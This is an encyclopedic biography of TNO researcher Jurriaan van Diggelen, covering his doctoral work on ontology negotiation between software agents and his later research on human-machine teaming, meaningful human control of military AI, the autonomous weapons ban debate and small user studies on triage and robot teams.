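# Jurriaan van Diggelen: from multi-agent systems research to military AI at TNO

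## Education, posts and current role

Jurriaan van Diggelen is a Dutch artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who studies how people and machines can work together, mainly in the armed forces. Van Diggelen received a doctorate from Utrecht University in 2007, with a thesis on communication between computer programs, and by 2010 had joined TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research. Van Diggelen's work there has focused on human-machine teams and, in later years, on how people keep control over military AI.

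### TNO and the Ministry of Defence

In 1947 the Netherlands gave most of its defence research to TNO (TNO, 2007), whereas most countries do theirs in government laboratories. TNO's relationship with the Ministry of Defence was "more or less noncommittal" at first but had become strategic by 2007. Around 2010 it involved 80 million euros of research a year (TNO, 2010).

TNO advises the ministry on AI and robots, helps to specify systems and tests them. TNO's *Autonomous abilities* explains that testing is needed because an autonomous system that malfunctions or misbehaves will hinder the operation it was meant to help. According to TNO's *From threat to resolve* (2026), researchers usually develop the knowledge first and then a prototype, which they try out in laboratories and simulations before taking it into realistic military surroundings. TNO wrote these descriptions itself, so they are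 better evidence of its tasks than of its results.

In November 2026 the ministry, TNO, the aerospace centre NLR and the maritime institute MARIN agreed to work together more closely, according to a notice accompanying NLR's *Balanced use of artificial intelligence*.

### Agents, human-machine teaming and meaningful human control

An agent is a program or robot that acts with some independence on behalf of a user or within a team. Shortly before van Diggelen's doctoral defence, the 24oranges news item *Computers learn to talk to each other* gave the example of an agent that searches for a cheap holiday. It could collect offers from the computers of airlines, hotels and travel agents, even though it would not know at first how to communicate with them. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that interact. Different developers often build these agents, which is one reason they may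 fail to understand each other.

Human-machine teaming adds people, and aims to design people and machines as members of one team who work together over time towards a shared objective. Van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht begin their case for it in *Teaming up with information agents* (2021) with the observation that AI hardly ever works alone. Someone has to give it instructions, correct it when necessary and interpret its results. An AI system therefore needs some ability to cooperate, as well as the ability to do its task. One example in TNO's *Human machine teaming* is a drone that flies largely by itself and relays exactly the information that people on the ground can use.

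Teams of this kind must have meaningful human control (MHC). TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* explains that, in general, this means people stay involved and in control when critical decisions come up, and bear the final responsibility. They may delegate a great deal to the machine in broad terms, as long as they can still make adjustments during the operation.

Van Diggelen's own definition of meaningful human control is stricter. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, 2023), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, says that humans must make all moral decisions. A moral decision is one that affects human values such as physical integrity, privacy or safety, either directly or through later decisions. This covers more than firing a weapon. For example, choosing where a surveillance drone points its camera could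 be a moral decision, because it may affect someone's privacy.

Humans can make these decisions before the moral problem arises, for example by setting limits on where a robot may go (prior control), or when it arises or shortly before (realtime control). Several people may exercise control at different moments, so meaningful human control is a property of the whole arrangement of people, technology and circumstances, which makes it hard to verify. Van Diggelen points out that an inspector can test a weapon for a banned chemical, but cannot find out whether it is under meaningful human control by examining the weapon alone.

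The phrase has also had a more futuristic use. At a NATO seminar on 27 June 2019, van Diggelen distinguished techno-centric, human-centric and collective perspectives on AI (*Meaningful Human Control*, 2019). From the techno-centric perspective, the problem is how to control a superintelligent AI, and the solution is to program human values into it. By contrast, the 2023 definition is about which decisions a soldier or commander has to make in person.

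### Utrecht University, to 2009

Van Diggelen studied Cognitive Artificial Intelligence, which combines AI with the study of human thinking, at Utrecht and took a doctorate there in AI and multi-agent systems. The source for the first degree is *Speakers' biographies* (2023), a webinar handout from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). It gives no dates for either degree.

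The date of the doctorate is nevertheless firm. The *List of dissertations 2007* from SIKS, a Dutch research school for information and knowledge systems, lists van Diggelen's defence on 21 March 2007. 24oranges had announced that date in advance, and the year matches the notice in *Abstracts of Recent PhDs*, a feature of the journal *The Knowledge Engineering Review*.

John-Jules Meyer was the promotor, the professor formally responsible for a Dutch doctorate. Robbert-Jan Beun, Frank Dignum and Rogier van Eijk were the co-promotors. The thesis, *Achieving semantic interoperability in multi-agent systems*, proposed a way for agents to build a shared vocabulary as needed.

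Van Diggelen continued to work with his supervisors. He and Dignum both gave Utrecht's Institute of Information and Computing Sciences as their address in *Developing Semantically Interoperable E-Commerce Systems*, a 2007 conference paper. He later wrote two papers with Beun, van Eijk and P. J. Werkhoven. *Agent Communication in Ubiquitous Computing* (2008) is about settings where many small computers surround the user. *Efficient semantic information exchange for ambient intelligence* (February 2009) examines how agents in such settings can handle large quantities of information while sending each other as little as possible. Utrecht's repository holds both papers, which is consistent with a continuing post at the university but does not prove one.

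### The move to TNO, 2009–2010

Van Diggelen turned to human-machine collaboration before moving to TNO. *Policy-based design of human-machine collaboration in manned space missions* (van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2009) was on the programme of a July 2009 conference in Pasadena, California, on information technology for space missions. An abstract with the same title lists three authors: van Diggelen at Utrecht University, Tim Grant at the company Science & Technology, and Mark Neerincx at TNO.

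By 2010 van Diggelen's address was TNO Human Factors. *Assessing Human-Agent Teams for Future Space Missions* (Smets, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2010), an article on testing such teams in computer simulations, lists him there with Nanja Smets and Neerincx. Their co-authors worked at Delft University of Technology, NASA's Ames Research Center and IHMC, an American research institute.

The move therefore probably took place in 2009 or 2010. It is difficult to be more exact because months can pass between writing a paper and publishing it, and an author may keep using an old address or hold two posts at once. Neither the UNIDIR biography nor the author note from Montreal gives a date or reason for the move. Van Diggelen had worked with Neerincx on the space research, which makes TNO an unsurprising destination, but it is only a guess that this collaboration led to the job.

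### The department and the collaborators

In January 2023 UNIDIR listed van Diggelen as working in TNO's department of Human-Machine Teaming at Soesterberg, near Utrecht. The department has three groups. The Human-AI-Robot-Teaming group develops and tests AI systems and robots that cooperate with people, the interaction group designs interfaces together with their users, and the third group studies control rooms and how the teams in them are organised. TNO has laboratories at Soesterberg for human-AI teams, telepresence robots and collaboration in virtual reality.

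The department has both military clients, including the Dutch navy and air force, and civilian ones, including Rijkswaterstaat (the national agency for roads and waterways) and ProRail (which manages the railway network). UNIDIR also named van Diggelen as leader of the defence research programme "Human-machine teaming". The programme has the same name as the department, but the department's work is not limited to defence, and UNIDIR did not describe van Diggelen as the department's head.

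Neerincx has written with van Diggelen since at least 2009. According to TNO's *Mark Neerincx*, Neerincx is a principal scientist at TNO and professor of human-centered computing at Delft, with research that ranges from defence teams to a robot companion for children with diabetes. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2025) give the same two affiliations for Neerincx in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*.

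Karel van den Bosch, also of TNO, worked with van Diggelen on a 2021 experiment in which health professionals and an artificial agent shared a medical task. The two also wrote *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) with Neerincx and Marc Steen, the chapter on which the Montreal summary is based. Jasper van der Waa led the 2021 experiment and is first author of three of his four publications with van Diggelen listed in TU Delft's repository. In November 2026, TNO published a profile of van der Waa's work on the responsible use of generative AI.

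Matthew Johnson's involvement is less well documented. The 2009 space paper lists an "M. Johnson" among its five authors, and the reference list of the 2023 chapter includes a paper by van Diggelen and Johnson for the seventh International Conference on Human-Agent Interaction. Neither entry includes Johnson's employer, so Johnson's affiliation at the time of the joint papers is unconfirmed.

### Two biographies from 2023

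In January 2023, UNIDIR listed van Diggelen as a "Senior Research Scientist". On 4 July 2023, the author note at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute listed him as "Senior Researcher Responsible Military AI and Human-machine Teaming".

The different titles may reflect a new job, but they could also be two English versions of one Dutch post, and an author writing for readers interested in ethics has a reason to mention responsible AI. The seniority and employer look the same in both. Both texts describe van Diggelen as chair of several NATO groups on meaningful human control.

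The January biography is fuller, and is the only one that describes van Diggelen as leader of the defence programme and of the ELSA Lab, a consortium on the ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI. The Montreal note's omission of these roles does not show that either had ended by July, because the note is only two sentences long.

People often write their own biographies for webinars and author notes. These are still good evidence that someone held a title on a particular date, since an employer or colleague could easily spot a false one, but they are much weaker evidence of influence. The phrase "chair of several NATO groups" shows that van Diggelen had a position, but not what the groups produced or whether any armed force changed its practice as a result. The same caution applies to his programme leadership, for which UNIDIR gave no budget, staff numbers or starting date.

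### Position since 2023

There is less evidence after 2023. Van Diggelen co-wrote a 2024 book chapter on the balance between humans and AI systems with nine others. TU Delft's repository lists it with three earlier joint papers, but this reflects shared authorship and is not evidence of a post at Delft.

In April 2025 van Diggelen was affiliated with TNO Defence, Safety and Security, according to *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare* (van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defending against foreign influence campaigns on social media. The paper gives a TNO email address for van Diggelen but no job title. The three co-authors worked at the Defence Science and Technology Group in Australia.

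That places van Diggelen at TNO in the spring of 2025, two years after the UNIDIR and Montreal biographies. It does not establish the rank or the department, because "Defence, Safety and Security" is a broader label than "Human-Machine Teaming". TNO's page on the department, with news items as recent as July 2026, describes teams and facilities but does not name their members. The titles "senior research scientist" and "programme leader" date from 2023, and it is unconfirmed whether van Diggelen still held either in December 2026.

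## Doctoral research on communication between software agents

Van Diggelen's doctoral thesis, *Achieving semantic interoperability in multi-agent systems*, deals with agents that need to exchange information but classify the world differently. The agents work out these differences while they exchange messages, hence the thesis's subtitle in SIKS's list, "a dialogue-based approach". His four supervisors (Meyer, Beun, Dignum and van Eijk) also co-wrote the main papers on the research.

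### Agents with different concepts

In computing, an ontology is the set of concepts an agent uses and the relations between them. For example, an agent that handles a news site's articles can use the site's list of topics as its ontology. Agents are semantically interoperable if they can interpret each other's messages correctly, which is difficult when their developers have chosen different concepts.

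In *Ontology negotiation in heterogeneous multi-agent systems*, Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues (2007) describe a user who wants articles on basketball from the agent of Moreover, a news provider. Yahoo's agent has suitable articles, but Yahoo files them under NBA, the American professional league. Moreover's agent has no concept called NBA and Yahoo's has none called Basketball, so a request from one to the other fails.

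Ontologies differ in detail as well as in names, and a word list solves only the difference in names. Reuters had one topic for sport at the time and Moreover had 20, so a message about tennis had no exact translation for a Reuters agent. Similar names can also mislead. In *Optimal communication vocabularies and heterogeneous ontologies* (van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues, 2004), a travel agent program has to match "mobile home", but not "mobile phone", to what it calls a camper.

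A single ontology for everyone, the obvious remedy, is hard to achieve because developers who do not know each other would have to agree on it, and news providers deliberately use different categories to set themselves apart. The 2004 paper also contains the more basic objection that a multi-agent system divides a problem among specialists, each of which needs concepts that suit its own task.

Developers could instead let the agents keep their own ontologies and write translations between them in advance. But in an open system nobody knows beforehand which agents will join, and the topics change. One of Yahoo's topics, Asian Tsunami Disaster, was clearly temporary. A central translation service could add translations later, but the agents would have to trust it and it might become overloaded. Van Diggelen and the supervisors therefore chose ontology negotiation, in which agents resolve differences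 among themselves, and only when those differences hinder communication. Bailin and Truszkowski coined the term in 2002.

### Sound and lossless communication

Exact translations often do not exist, so the agents need a criterion for when an approximate one is good enough. The thesis uses two, soundness and losslessness. Both treat a concept c as the set of things it covers, written I(c). For example, the concept "tennis" covers all web pages about tennis. Suppose the sender tries to convey a concept c from its ontology, and the receiver interprets the message as a concept e from its own.

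- Communication is sound if I(c) ⊆ I(e), which means that everything covered by c is also covered by e.
- Communication is lossless if e is the most specific of the receiver's own concepts for which this is true.

Suppose the receiver has the concept Ball & Racquet Games and, below it, Lawn Tennis. If it interprets a message about racquet games as Ball & Racquet Games, the communication is sound and lossless, because the receiver has no closer concept. Interpreting "tennis" the same way is sound but loses information, because Lawn Tennis is closer. Interpreting "sports" as Ball & Racquet Games is unsound, because many sports need neither a ball nor a racquet.

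Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues call this kind of communication "subjectively lossless" in *Ontology Negotiation* because losslessness depends on the receiver. An agent with no concepts for science topics may classify a science report under the catch-all concept Article, and the communication still counts as lossless. The criterion guarantees that the receiver could not have classified the report more precisely with its own concepts, but the result may be of little use to the agent's user.

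### Why the shared ontology stays small

The agents could avoid all loss by merging their ontologies completely. In an open system, however, the merged ontology would keep growing as new agents joined, so it would become slow to process and newcomers would have a lot to learn. An empty shared ontology would avoid these problems, but the agents could not use it to communicate anything. As van Diggelen and colleagues had already set out in 2004, the aim is to find the smallest set of shared concepts that is still accurate enough.

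Agents use the concepts they acquire from each other only for communication. They keep their original concepts unchanged because their stored knowledge depends on them. An acquired concept therefore works like a dictionary note, such as "Yahoo's NBA falls under my Basketball".

### The three layers of ANEMONE

A system called ANEMONE ("An Effective Minimal Ontology Negotiation Environment") carries out the negotiation. Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues first presented it in 2006, in *ANEMONE*. It has three layers, and the agents move to a lower one only if they have to, because learning a concept from examples takes much more computing than exchanging ordinary messages. Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues call this approach "lazy" in *Combining normal communication with ontology alignment* (2005).

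Every conversation starts with **normal communication**, in which the sender looks for the most specific shared concept that covers what it wants to convey. This may be broader than the concept it has in mind. 24oranges gave the example of an agent that gets no result for "football" and tries "sports". The sender may also try a more specific concept that is not known to be shared, in case the receiver has it. The sender marks the message as exact if the term means the same as the intended concept.

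If the receiver does not have the term, the agents switch to concept definition. If it has the term but suspects the message is too broad, it first asks for a more specific one. The rule for this draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation. The sender has to use the most specific shared concept that fits, so if Tennis is shared and the sender chose Sports, the receiver can infer that the message is not about tennis. The receiver asks for more detail only if it has narrower or overlapping concepts that it cannot rule out this way.

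In **concept definition**, the sender describes the unknown concept through its relations to shared concepts. The unknown concept may be narrower than a shared one, broader, equivalent, overlapping or disjoint (with no members in common). The definition is adequate if the receiver can work out how the new concept relates to every concept in its ontology, and the agents then return to normal communication. They switch to concept explication if any relation is still unknown, or if they share no concepts to define the new one with.

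In **concept explication**, the sender provides examples that belong to the concept and examples that do not. The receiver has a classifier for each of its own concepts, a program that decides whether an item belongs to that concept. It runs the examples through every classifier and calculates the true positive rate (TPR), the share of positive examples the classifier accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR), the share of negative examples it rejects.

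With perfect classifiers and every possible example, two concepts would be equivalent only if both rates were exactly 1. Real classifiers make mistakes, so the news agents in the 2007 paper used more tolerant limits:

| TPR | TNR | The receiver's concept, compared with the new one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | 0.75 or more | Equivalent |
| 0.75 or more | Below 0.75 | Broader |
| Between 0.4 and 0.75 | 0.75 or more | Narrower |
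| Between 0.4 and 0.75 | Below 0.75 | Overlapping |
| 0.4 or less | Any | Disjoint |

Tolerant limits allow the agents to draw more conclusions from each other's messages, but more of these conclusions will be wrong.

### The basketball example

Van Diggelen and colleagues recorded a dialogue between the Yahoo and Moreover agents that passes through all three layers. Yahoo's agent had already taught its general sports topic to Moreover's agent, which had concluded from the examples that this topic overlapped with its own Basketball topic but not with its Tennis or Boxing topics.

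Yahoo's agent now had NBA news to pass on, and began in normal communication with the shared concept Sports. Moreover's agent could translate this only as Article, its most general concept. Because Basketball overlapped with Sports, the message might have been too broad, so Moreover's agent requested something more specific. Yahoo's agent sent the term NBA, which Moreover's agent did not have.

The agents switched to concept definition, and Yahoo's agent defined NBA as a part of Sports News. This ruled out Tennis and Boxing, but the definition was inadequate because NBA could still have been inside Basketball, partly inside it or completely outside it.

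In concept explication, Moreover's Basketball classifier accepted all the NBA articles (a TPR of 1) and rejected only about half of the other examples (a TNR of 0.51), so Moreover's agent concluded that Basketball was broader than NBA. The agents returned to normal communication, Yahoo's agent resent its message, and Moreover's agent translated NBA as Basketball. The exchange took ten messages. Because NBA was now a shared concept, the next NBA article would need only a message and an acknowledgement.

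### Mathematical proofs

The 2007 paper proves two properties of the protocol. The first is that communication is sound. The sender's term d is at least as broad as the intended concept c, and the receiver's translation e is at least as broad as d, so I(c) ⊆ I(d) ⊆ I(e).

The second property is that communication is lossless whenever the receiver accepts a message. Van Diggelen and colleagues prove this by contradiction, supposing that the receiver accepted a message although it had a closer concept than the one it used. The closer concept must be narrower than the sender's term or overlap with it. The receiver would therefore have asked for more detail, unless a narrower shared concept covered the closer one. But in that case the sender would have broken the rules for sending, which required it to use that shared concept.

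The proofs apply to any pair of ontologies that satisfies the assumptions, and test runs could not establish such a general result. But the assumptions are strong. The relations recorded in each ontology must be correct, and the agents must refer to the same set of objects and agree on which concepts they share. Explication is guaranteed to produce correct relations only if the classifiers are perfect and the sender can show every object.

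The news agents did not meet these conditions. The Moreover agent concluded, probably wrongly, that Yahoo's sports topic was disjoint from Tennis. This did no harm in the NBA dialogue, because NBA articles are not about tennis, but in other cases the agent could accept a message about a tennis match and infer that it was not about tennis.

### Simulation experiments

In a large group, agents may learn many different words for the same thing. In *A decentralized approach for establishing a shared communication vocabulary*, Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues (2005) used simulations to study how a group could settle on one word.

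The simulated agents communicated a single meaning, and each started with its own word for it, as an English, a French and a Dutch agent might start with "cheese", "fromage" and "kaas". At each step the program picked a sender and a receiver at random. If the receiver did not know the word, the sender taught it. The experiments compared rules for choosing which word to send.

The first experiment had 20 agents that could all contact each other. When every agent kept using its own word, it took about 2,400 steps before they all understood each other. Agents that adopted words from others needed far fewer.

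The second experiment had 1,000 agents. When they used the word they had received most often, only one word was left after about 35,000 steps, by which time each agent had been the sender 35 times on average. When they used the word they had received most recently, nine words were still in use after 100,000 steps. Van Diggelen and colleagues had proved that this second rule would eventually lead to a single word, with a probability approaching 1. The proof does not establish how long this takes, and the simulation showed that it takes too long to be practical.

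The third experiment used a network structured like the World Wide Web, in which a few agents have many contacts and most have few. It again had 1,000 agents, with 3.11 contacts on average and 50 at most. The rule of using the most frequent word now left at least 140 words in use, because most agents had too few contacts to find out which word was the most common. Giving more weight to words from well-connected agents helped, but the group still did not settle on one word.

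These simulations can compare rules in groups much larger than the news system's, and they revealed a problem that would not show up among a handful of agents. They do not test ANEMONE's translations, because with only one meaning and exact definitions, no information could be lost.

### The case study with internet news agents

For the case study, van Diggelen and colleagues built four agents, one each for the BBC, Moreover, Reuters and Yahoo, and gave each a small selection of its provider's real topics. The agents collected news for two months, until they had about 200 articles per topic, and used these to train their classifiers. At the start, the agents shared only the most general concept.

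The 2007 paper reports nine successive conversations, and in each the receiver eventually accepted the message. The middle layer proved useful when the Reuters agent defined Business News as disjoint from both Sports and Science News. The Yahoo agent could then work out all the remaining relations without examples, which saved some time because an explication took around 10 seconds on a 2.5 GHz Pentium 4.

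Some of the results were less convincing. The Reuters agent treated Yahoo's Science News as equivalent to its own Science on the basis of a TPR of 0.76, just above the limit. In another experiment, the BBC agent decided that Yahoo's Science News was disjoint from its own Science/Nature. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that the classifiers would improve if the agents trained them on a wider range of articles. The BBC agent, for example, had no sports articles to train on. They also point out that the correct answer is not always clear, because two providers may mean different things by "science".

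The case study shows that the protocol can work with real news and imperfect classifiers, but the paper gives no overall error rate, and the researchers left an evaluation with users for later. They believed the findings would apply to open multi-agent systems in general, but four agents with short lists of topics are a narrow basis for that.

Without a shared ontology, the sender could pass on each article for the receiver to classify. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that this takes more computing, and that it is impossible if, for instance, the sender wants payment before showing the article. It is also unclear how an agent could request articles on a topic this way.

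The method works well for news because all the agents can read the articles. A program that stores information about hotels usually cannot observe a hotel, so it cannot learn from examples in the same way. For such cases, the researchers suggest replacing explication with a translation dictionary or human experts and keeping the other two layers.

Van Diggelen and Dignum proposed a similar combination for e-commerce. In their example, a travel agent program has to deal with a French airline's agent that calls a flight a "voyage en avion". They doubted that standardisation alone could solve such problems, since an ontology for all of e-commerce would need to include every company's product names. Instead, developers would standardise some concepts and write translations for others in advance, and the agents would negotiate about the rest.

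## Design methods and experiments on human-machine teams at TNO

In his doctoral research, van Diggelen studied programs that had to interpret each other's messages. At TNO he turned to how people and machines can share a task, and who should make the decisions when a task affects someone's life or rights. He and his colleagues described possible teams, built simulations of them and asked professionals to try them out, rather than proving theorems as he had before.

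### From tools to teammates

*From tools to teammates*, a conference paper on teams of humans, software agents and robots, came out in July 2009. The reference list of *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* lists J. M. Bradshaw as first author, with M. Johnson and van Diggelen among the co-authors. A tool here does exactly what its user instructs, while a teammate also coordinates its work with others, takes on a role that suits its abilities and keeps the rest of the team informed.

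Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) designed SAIL, a software layer that developers can add to an existing autonomous system so that it shares relevant information, explains its actions and accepts new directions. They built a prototype with a simulated swarm of surveillance drones. Van Diggelen and colleagues also made a tool in which people and software agents investigate an incident together, because a person could not correct agents that worked alone or keep them away from sensitive sources.

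The designer of such a team still has to decide who does what, and when. In *Developing effective and resilient human-agent teamwork using team design patterns*, Van Diggelen, Neerincx and colleagues proposed a library of team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of how humans and machines divide tasks and hand them over. They argued that designing each member separately is not enough because a team's behaviour emerges from the interactions between its members.

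In 2019 van Diggelen and Matthew Johnson introduced a simple drawing language for the patterns. In one pattern, phased autonomy, a person starts a task manually and then passes it to a machine. The drawing shows the handover as a separate phase, after which the person still pays a little attention to the machine in case they have to take the task back. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that designers often overlook such details.

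Later versions of the language also cover moral decisions. Red blocks stand for moral tasks and blue blocks for other tasks. Humans have a heart, which stands for their moral values. A machine may have no heart, half a heart if it can only recognise a moral decision, or a full heart if it can also make one.

### Making a moral decision and carrying it out

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch, Neerincx and Steen applied the patterns to defence in the 2023 chapter. Their definition of meaningful human control reserves moral decisions for humans but allows a machine to carry out a decision a human has already made. With a guided torpedo, for example, the crew makes the moral decision at launch and the torpedo only executes it.

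Other weapons are harder to classify. A naval mine may explode when it recognises the sound of a particular ship, and an unmanned vessel may attack any contact that its software classifies as a threat. The more freedom a machine has to interpret its orders, the closer it comes to making the decision itself. The four researchers accept that there is no clear boundary and leave the matter to expert judgement. This is a weak point in the definition, because it could not settle a disagreement between two experts about the unmanned vessel.

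Humans must also have the time, information and situational awareness to make the decisions they are responsible for. A self-driving car that suddenly returns control to its driver in difficult traffic does not meet this condition. The driver would then take the blame for a design fault, a problem M. C. Elish called the "moral crumple zone".

Even a well-informed soldier may find the decision hard. The chapter retells an American colonel's account from Afghanistan of Taliban fighters shooting from the roof of a small apartment building that might have had families inside. The soldiers could destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military objective, but these principles gave little guidance when nobody knew who was in the building.

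### Two ways to control a surveillance drone

Van Diggelen and colleagues use a surveillance drone to compare real-time control with prior control. The drone searches at low altitude over an area where civilians may turn up. Flying low gives a better view but intrudes more on their privacy.

In pattern 5, the drone flies by itself while a human monitors what it observes. A human who notices civilians takes over and decides whether the drone should stay low or climb. The human can take the actual circumstances into account, but must notice the civilians in time and know enough about the situation to respond. The human also has to keep watching during long periods when nothing happens, which the researchers describe as dull and time-consuming.

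In pattern 6, the human decides before the flight that the drone may not fly low over civilians, and the drone keeps to that limit. This gives the human more time to think, and nobody has to take over during the mission. But the human has to decide with less accurate information. A limit that seemed sensible at the briefing may turn out badly if, for example, an armed group is hiding among the civilians. The drone also has to recognise civilians by itself, so the limit would not protect civilians it fails to detect.

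The 2023 chapter gives three reasons why armed forces want autonomous machines. The radio link may fail or the enemy may jam it, events may move too fast for a human operator, or there may be too many robots for the available staff. A human would struggle to take over in any of these situations, so prior control is likely to matter most where autonomy is most useful. The researchers recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and using real-time control for last-minute changes. They stress that a pattern can support meaningful human control but cannot guarantee it.

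### Three routes to meaningful human control

Better teamwork of this kind is one of three routes in the chapter. It also includes AI that advises a commander, for instance by estimating the civilian harm an attack would cause. The AI explains its advice so that the commander trusts it neither too much nor too little.

Another route is to ban autonomy in certain contexts. An army could allow armed land robots on open battlefields but not in towns, where civilians are more likely to be. Navies already do something similar with Goalkeeper, a gun system that can fire at incoming missiles by itself. They use its autonomous mode only in open waters, where it can identify targets clearly and falling debris does less harm. The researchers call the conditions in which a system behaves acceptably its "moral operational design domain". If a system is very harmful and too unpredictable, there may be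 no such conditions, and it would then be banned completely.

The remaining route is artificial morality, giving the machine a model of human values so that it can make moral decisions itself. The surveillance drone would then choose its own altitude. This seems to contradict the rule that machines make no moral decisions. Van Diggelen and colleagues reply that humans might still have indirect control if all the values in the model came from them, and that this may be the only feasible kind of control over highly capable machines in complex situations. However, their own definition also excludes any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision, and a drone that weighs privacy against security seems to do that. Pattern 10, a more modest version, fits the definition better because the machine only recognises that a situation is morally sensitive and leaves the decision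 to a human.

### The argument against a general ban

According to the chapter, the campaign Stop Killer Robots and the peace organisation PAX support a ban on all lethal autonomous weapons that are not under meaningful human control. Van Diggelen and colleagues object that such control is difficult to verify because it is not a property of the weapon alone. They also object that if an army had to give up a robot that did not meet the standard in every possible situation, soldiers might have to face enemy fire in its place.

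Stop Killer Robots agrees with part of the first objection. Its *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) explains that any weapon counts as autonomous when its user sets it to use sensors to find and attack targets without further human approval, so autonomous weapons are not a class of weapon like landmines.

The campaign does not propose to ban everything in this category. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* lists two prohibitions:

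- weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, for example because nobody can limit where or how long they operate, or because the type of target could change during a mission without human approval
- weapons that use sensors to target people, even if a human is in control

Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, but their users would have to understand both the weapon and the place where they use it.

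These prohibitions are easier to verify than meaningful human control as a whole. An inspector could check whether a weapon has a time limit, or whether its software has a category for people, without judging the military organisation around it. But an army could change the software after the inspection, and the rules for the remaining weapons would still depend on what users understood at the time. Docherty (2020) called for "rigorous verification measures" in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a paper for the campaign, but did not describe how they would work.

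Docherty did answer the complaint that the concept is too abstract for a treaty. International criminal law already holds commanders responsible for forces under their "effective command and control", and courts have clarified such phrases over time. A comparison by van Diggelen and colleagues supports this answer. They expect research on meaningful human control to develop as safety research did after the arrival of cars, aeroplanes and factories. Safety, too, depends on people and circumstances as well as the machine, yet governments regulate it through training, technical standards and legal norms. The difficulty of verification is therefore a reason to write a ban carefully, but not a strong reason to reject one.

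The two sides also agree about missile defence. Docherty expected that a treaty would probably not restrict Phalanx, an American system similar to Goalkeeper, because it operates within tight limits, fires at munitions and allows a human to override it.

Van Diggelen and colleagues disagree with Stop Killer Robots about machines that target people. The chapter's proposal would allow an armed robot on an open battlefield, whereas the campaign would ban the robot if it selected people by sensor. Stop Killer Robots argues that such weapons reduce people to data points, and that keeping civilians out of an area does not solve the problem. Soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender are also protected by law, and they are most likely to be on the battlefield. The verification argument does not resolve this problem, because a ban on targeting people applies whether or not a human is in control.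 Van Diggelen and colleagues would have to rely on their other objection, that robots can protect their own side's soldiers, and show that this benefit outweighs the danger to people who can no longer fight.

The treaty talks have not settled this disagreement. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots objects that governments' draft text does not address weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross also proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target humans directly (ICRC working paper, 2026), though its aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons" (ICRC, 2026). In November 2026 governments agreed to develop rules within two years but left open whether these would be legally binding ("U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty", The Science Diplomat, November 2026).

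### Three team designs for medical triage

Van Diggelen and his colleagues also tested how much control people feel they have in different teams. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) simulated a hospital during a pandemic. Seven health professionals had to send patients to intensive care, to a general ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients became sicker while they waited.

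Each professional first treated 16 patients alone and then worked with an agent in three team designs, always in the same order:

| Team design | What the agent did | What the professional did |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommended care and estimated survival chances | Made every decision |
| Divided tasks | Decided most cases and referred dilemmas | Decided the referred cases and could change the division |
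| Autonomous agent | Made every decision | Watched, and could adjust the agent's values only afterwards |

In the last two designs, the agent scored each patient, giving 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. The professional had stated beforehand whether age, profession, gender and having children should affect a patient's priority, and each preference added or subtracted 0.25. A score of 2.5 or more led to intensive care, and a score from 1.5 up to 2.5 led to the ward. A patient with average symptoms could therefore get an intensive care bed if two preferences counted in the patient's favour and none counted against.

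When two patients had the same score and only one bed was left, the agent in the divided design referred both to the professional, while the autonomous agent gave the bed to the first patient. The divided design used a much narrower idea of a moral decision than the 2023 chapter, which would count any choice that affects a patient's physical integrity.

The professionals thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Five ranked the advice design first, mainly because it left all the decisions to them. Six ranked the autonomous agent last because they could not overrule it, and the seventh liked it only if a human could overrule it. In the divided design, five found it hard to keep an overview. The agent might fill the last bed while they were considering another patient, so they felt they had to watch its cases as well as their own.

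None of the professionals felt that stating their values in advance gave them control, even though some noticed that the agent followed those values. This raises doubts about prior control, on which van Diggelen later relied heavily, though it does not show that prior control fails. A machine may respect people's values without making them feel in charge. But the professionals also felt less responsible for the agent's decisions than for their own, and van der Waa and colleagues warn that people who do not feel responsible will lack the motivation to exercise control.

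The advice design gave the professionals the strongest sense of control but still left them open to undue influence. Many changed their decision when the agent disagreed with them. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". In fact, the advice came from the answers of ten people who were not medical experts and who had assigned care without any shortage of beds. The agent offered explanations that could have helped the professionals judge its advice, but under time pressure they rarely read them.

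The professionals rated the realism of the task and its pressures at about 76 out of 100. The researchers had recruited them through personal and professional networks, and one participant missed the divided design because of a technical fault. The designs were always presented in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected opinions of the later ones. The study can identify problems that a designer should expect, but it is too small to measure how much better one design is than another.

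### Eight soldiers and an unarmed robot

In the military study in the 2023 chapter, the Dutch Ministry of Defence wanted to explore the use of medium-sized robots, and the researchers wanted to find out early which moral issues soldiers would raise. They chose a robot dog with cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers, and gave it the abilities they expected such robots to have in about eight years. It had no weapons, because the ministry did not plan to arm such robots.

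The story took place in Maresland, a fictional country with a United Nations peace mission. An explosion had damaged a block of flats, and nobody knew whether it was an accident or an attack. One team had to rescue victims while another secretly gathered information about possible attackers. Each team had three soldiers and five robots. The researchers included situations in which a robot was out of sight, searched a house, helped decide which victims needed care first, or lost its network connection.

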